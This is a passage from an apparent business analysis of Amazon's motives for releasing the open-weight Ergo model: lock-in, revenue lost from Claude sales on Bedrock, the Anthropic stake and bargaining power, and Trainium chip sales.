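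Most companies cannot do much with a 626 GB model file, which protects AWS from losing many customers to self-hosting. But the size also makes the release look less useful, because if nearly everyone will use a paid host anyway, Amazon might have won the same customers with a closed model.

Customers can value being able to leave AWS even if they never do. Starting on Bedrock is less risky with Ergo than with a closed model such as Nova Premier, because the customer can move Ergo to another host if Amazon raises the price or loses interest. Jassy argued on the earnings call that customers want to be able to switch models and providers, so Amazon evidently believes that fear of lock-in affects sales.

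Customers with sensitive data may not need to leave AWS either. Felix Schoenherr, who runs AWS in Switzerland, told Netzwoche that Ergo should appeal to many customers when combined with Nitro, a security technology meant to keep even Amazon from reading their data. He added that he hadn't yet tried the model.

The whole argument depends on how many customers AWS gains because they are free to leave, and that number is unknown. Amazon could estimate it by asking new Ergo customers on Bedrock whether they would have bought a closed version, but outsiders have no comparable evidence.

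### What Ergo could cost AWS in other sales

Some Ergo customers will switch from Claude, and AWS may earn less from them because it keeps part of the price when it sells Claude. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* explains that Anthropic counts the full price as revenue and records the cloud company's share as a sales and marketing cost.

The coding job that costs $0.55 on Ergo costs about $4.40 on Claude Opus 4.8. If AWS keeps 20% of the Claude price, it gets $0.88, so a customer who switches to Ergo would have to run 1.6 times as many jobs to bring in the same revenue. AWS also has to pay for Ergo's computing. If 40% of the $0.55 is left after costs, the customer would have to run four times as many jobs to leave AWS with $0.88. The 20% and the 40% are only illustrations, but AWS takes in more from the Claude job whenever its share is above 12.5%.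 It may also earn money from Anthropic for the computing behind that job.

Anthropic's contract limits how much Amazon would lose if Ergo took work from Claude. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) explains that Anthropic must spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, whether or not it uses the capacity. Anthropic would still owe that minimum, which averages about $11 billion a year, though the contract does not guarantee that Anthropic will have the money.

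The stronger defence of Ergo is that customers will move some work from Claude to cheap models whatever Amazon does. If a customer was about to move to Kimi on another company's service, AWS gains the whole sale by offering Ergo. Amazon would lose money only on customers who would otherwise have stayed with a more expensive model on Bedrock. Many of those customers will probably stay anyway, because Ergo is weak on long jobs.

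### Supplier, investor and competitor

Amazon has invested much more in Anthropic than it had when it launched Nova. By the end of 2024 it had promised $8 billion, which it finished paying in late 2025. It then bought $5 billion of shares twice in the second quarter of 2026. This brought its total investment to $18 billion by 30 June, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google’s $10 Billion Option* (2026). Anthropic can draw up to $15 billion more, in steps of $5 billion, as it reaches agreed milestones for computing capacity.

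The investment is now worth far more than Amazon paid. Fortune (2026) reported that Amazon valued its holdings at $74.2 billion in early 2026, based on a $380 billion valuation of Anthropic. Investors later valued Anthropic at $965 billion. In the second quarter, Amazon recorded $53.4 billion in income from outside its normal operations, most of it from Anthropic, according to Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Booked a $53.4 Billion Gain, Mostly From Anthropic*.

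These gains give Amazon a reason not to start a price war. Zinner reports that a 12% cap on Amazon's ownership of Anthropic has already stopped some of its loans from turning into shares, so its stake is probably close to 12%. At Anthropic's $965 billion valuation, each 1% fall in its value would cost Amazon about $1.2 billion, as much as Bedrock would charge for 2 billion long coding jobs on Ergo. Anthropic is exposed to falling prices because its computing bills are fixed and many of its customers can leave with little or no notice. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, reports that Anthropic warned investors that it might have to cut token prices. Ergo alone is unlikely to force such a cut, since Kimi and other strong open-weight models were already available.

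Anthropic is also one of AWS's largest customers. 鲍 puts AWS's backlog, the work customers have ordered but AWS has not yet delivered, at $578 billion. If the backlog includes all of Anthropic's minimum, Anthropic accounts for almost a fifth of it. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, points out that Anthropic pays only as the cloud companies deliver the capacity. Amazon is therefore building data centres for a customer whose future income is uncertain. If Anthropic needed less than it ordered, Amazon could use some of the spare Trainium chips for Ergo. No executive has given this as a reason for building the model, but it would be a sensible precaution.

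OpenAI signed a new agreement with AWS in the third quarter, and AWS added GPT-6 Astra and other OpenAI models to Bedrock. AWS began a public preview of Bedrock Managed Agents, a service for building agents with OpenAI's technology. Ergo competes with both companies' models, but AWS is still adding ways to sell them.

The clearest example came at re:Invent itself, where AWS said it will let customers run Claude in their own data centres, Netzwoche reports. A bank that wants to keep its code on its own premises could then use a model that is much better than Ergo at long coding projects. Ergo would still be cheaper, and the bank could alter its weights or move them anywhere, but privacy would be a weaker reason to choose it. The announcement also counts against the idea that Amazon released Ergo to drive Claude out of Bedrock, because Amazon would hardly have given Claude a new market in the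 same week.

### Bargaining power

A company that depends on one supplier mostly has to accept that supplier's terms. Amazon can improve its bargaining position by having its own model, even if few customers choose it.

Suppose AWS earns $100 from customers who use one developer's models on Bedrock. If negotiations failed and the developer left, some of those customers would switch to other Bedrock models and AWS would keep $20, a loss of $80. If more customers stayed because Ergo was available, and AWS kept $40, the loss would fall to $60. With less to lose, AWS could hold out for a larger share of each sale. Ergo would then earn money for AWS even if nobody used it, as long as AWS and the developer both believed that customers would switch.

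Amazon cannot get the same influence from its shares in Anthropic. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a class of non-voting stock held mainly by strategic business partners, while a company set up by the founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters. Anthropic can also use other cloud companies, and has committed at least $121.3 billion to Google and $44.9 billion to Microsoft. It treats Amazon, Google and Microsoft as competitors.

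Anthropic also depends on Amazon, however. Sales through cloud companies' marketplaces made up 48% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, or about $7.8 billion, compared with 11% in 2023. Anthropic could not easily stop selling through Bedrock even if Amazon had no model of its own. Ergo is also a poor substitute for Claude on the work Claude does best, so Anthropic could reasonably doubt that customers with very long coding tasks would switch.

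For routine coding the threat is more believable, but Bedrock already offered OpenAI models and several Chinese ones for that work. Unlike them, Ergo can't be withdrawn from Amazon, and a ban on Chinese models wouldn't affect it. It therefore adds something to Amazon's bargaining power, though probably less than it would have in 2024, when Bedrock had fewer strong alternatives and Goldman suggested this motive for Nova.

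Gualtieri's comparison with Amazon's other in-house products fits this motive, since a shop with its own batteries can more easily resist a price rise from a famous brand, even if most shoppers still prefer the brand. Amazon's chips are a closer comparison. AWS rents out Nvidia's chips alongside its own Trainium, and Herrera notes that at re:Invent it promoted Trainium while boasting about its huge clusters of Nvidia chips. Trainium gives AWS a cheaper option and more bargaining power with Nvidia. But Amazon doesn't give away its chip designs, and a closed Ergo would have increased its bargaining power with Anthropic just as much.

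### Which explanations fit

A good explanation has to account for two decisions, because Amazon could have built Ergo and kept the weights to itself.

| Explanation | Why build a model? | Why release the weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Selling computing on AWS | Gives customers more to run there | May attract customers who fear lock-in |
| Selling Trainium outside AWS | Gives buyers a model tuned for the chip | Lets buyers test and run it themselves |
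| Bargaining power | Provides a substitute for suppliers' models | Little reason |
| Internal savings | Cuts the cost of Amazon's own software work | No reason |
| Reputation | Answers doubts about Amazon's ability in AI | Attracts attention and goodwill from developers |

Bargaining power and internal savings could explain why Amazon built Ergo. Diamant's account of when Amazon's engineers prefer Ergo supports the savings motive, and Amazon's reliance on Anthropic and OpenAI makes the bargaining motive plausible. But neither motive explains why Amazon released the weights. At most, free weights could lower the prices of closed models across the market, which would help Amazon as a buyer but hurt it as a shareholder in Anthropic.

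The other three explanations fit both decisions, and the known facts do not yet show which of them are correct. The licence's limit on hosting suggests that Amazon wanted to sell computing more than to improve its reputation. The planned sale of Trainium outside AWS in late 2027 also fits the release, but those buyers would run Ergo in their own buildings, where AWS would earn money from the hardware rather than the tokens. Amazon may well want both kinds of income.

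Amazon's dealings with other large hosts could help show which of these motives matters most. If it lets Google and Microsoft offer Ergo for a small fee, it probably cares more about reputation or wide adoption than hosting revenue. If it refuses, or allows hosting only on Trainium, selling its own computing is the more likely motive. Whether Amazon gives away its next model will be further evidence, particularly if that model is good enough to compete with Claude.
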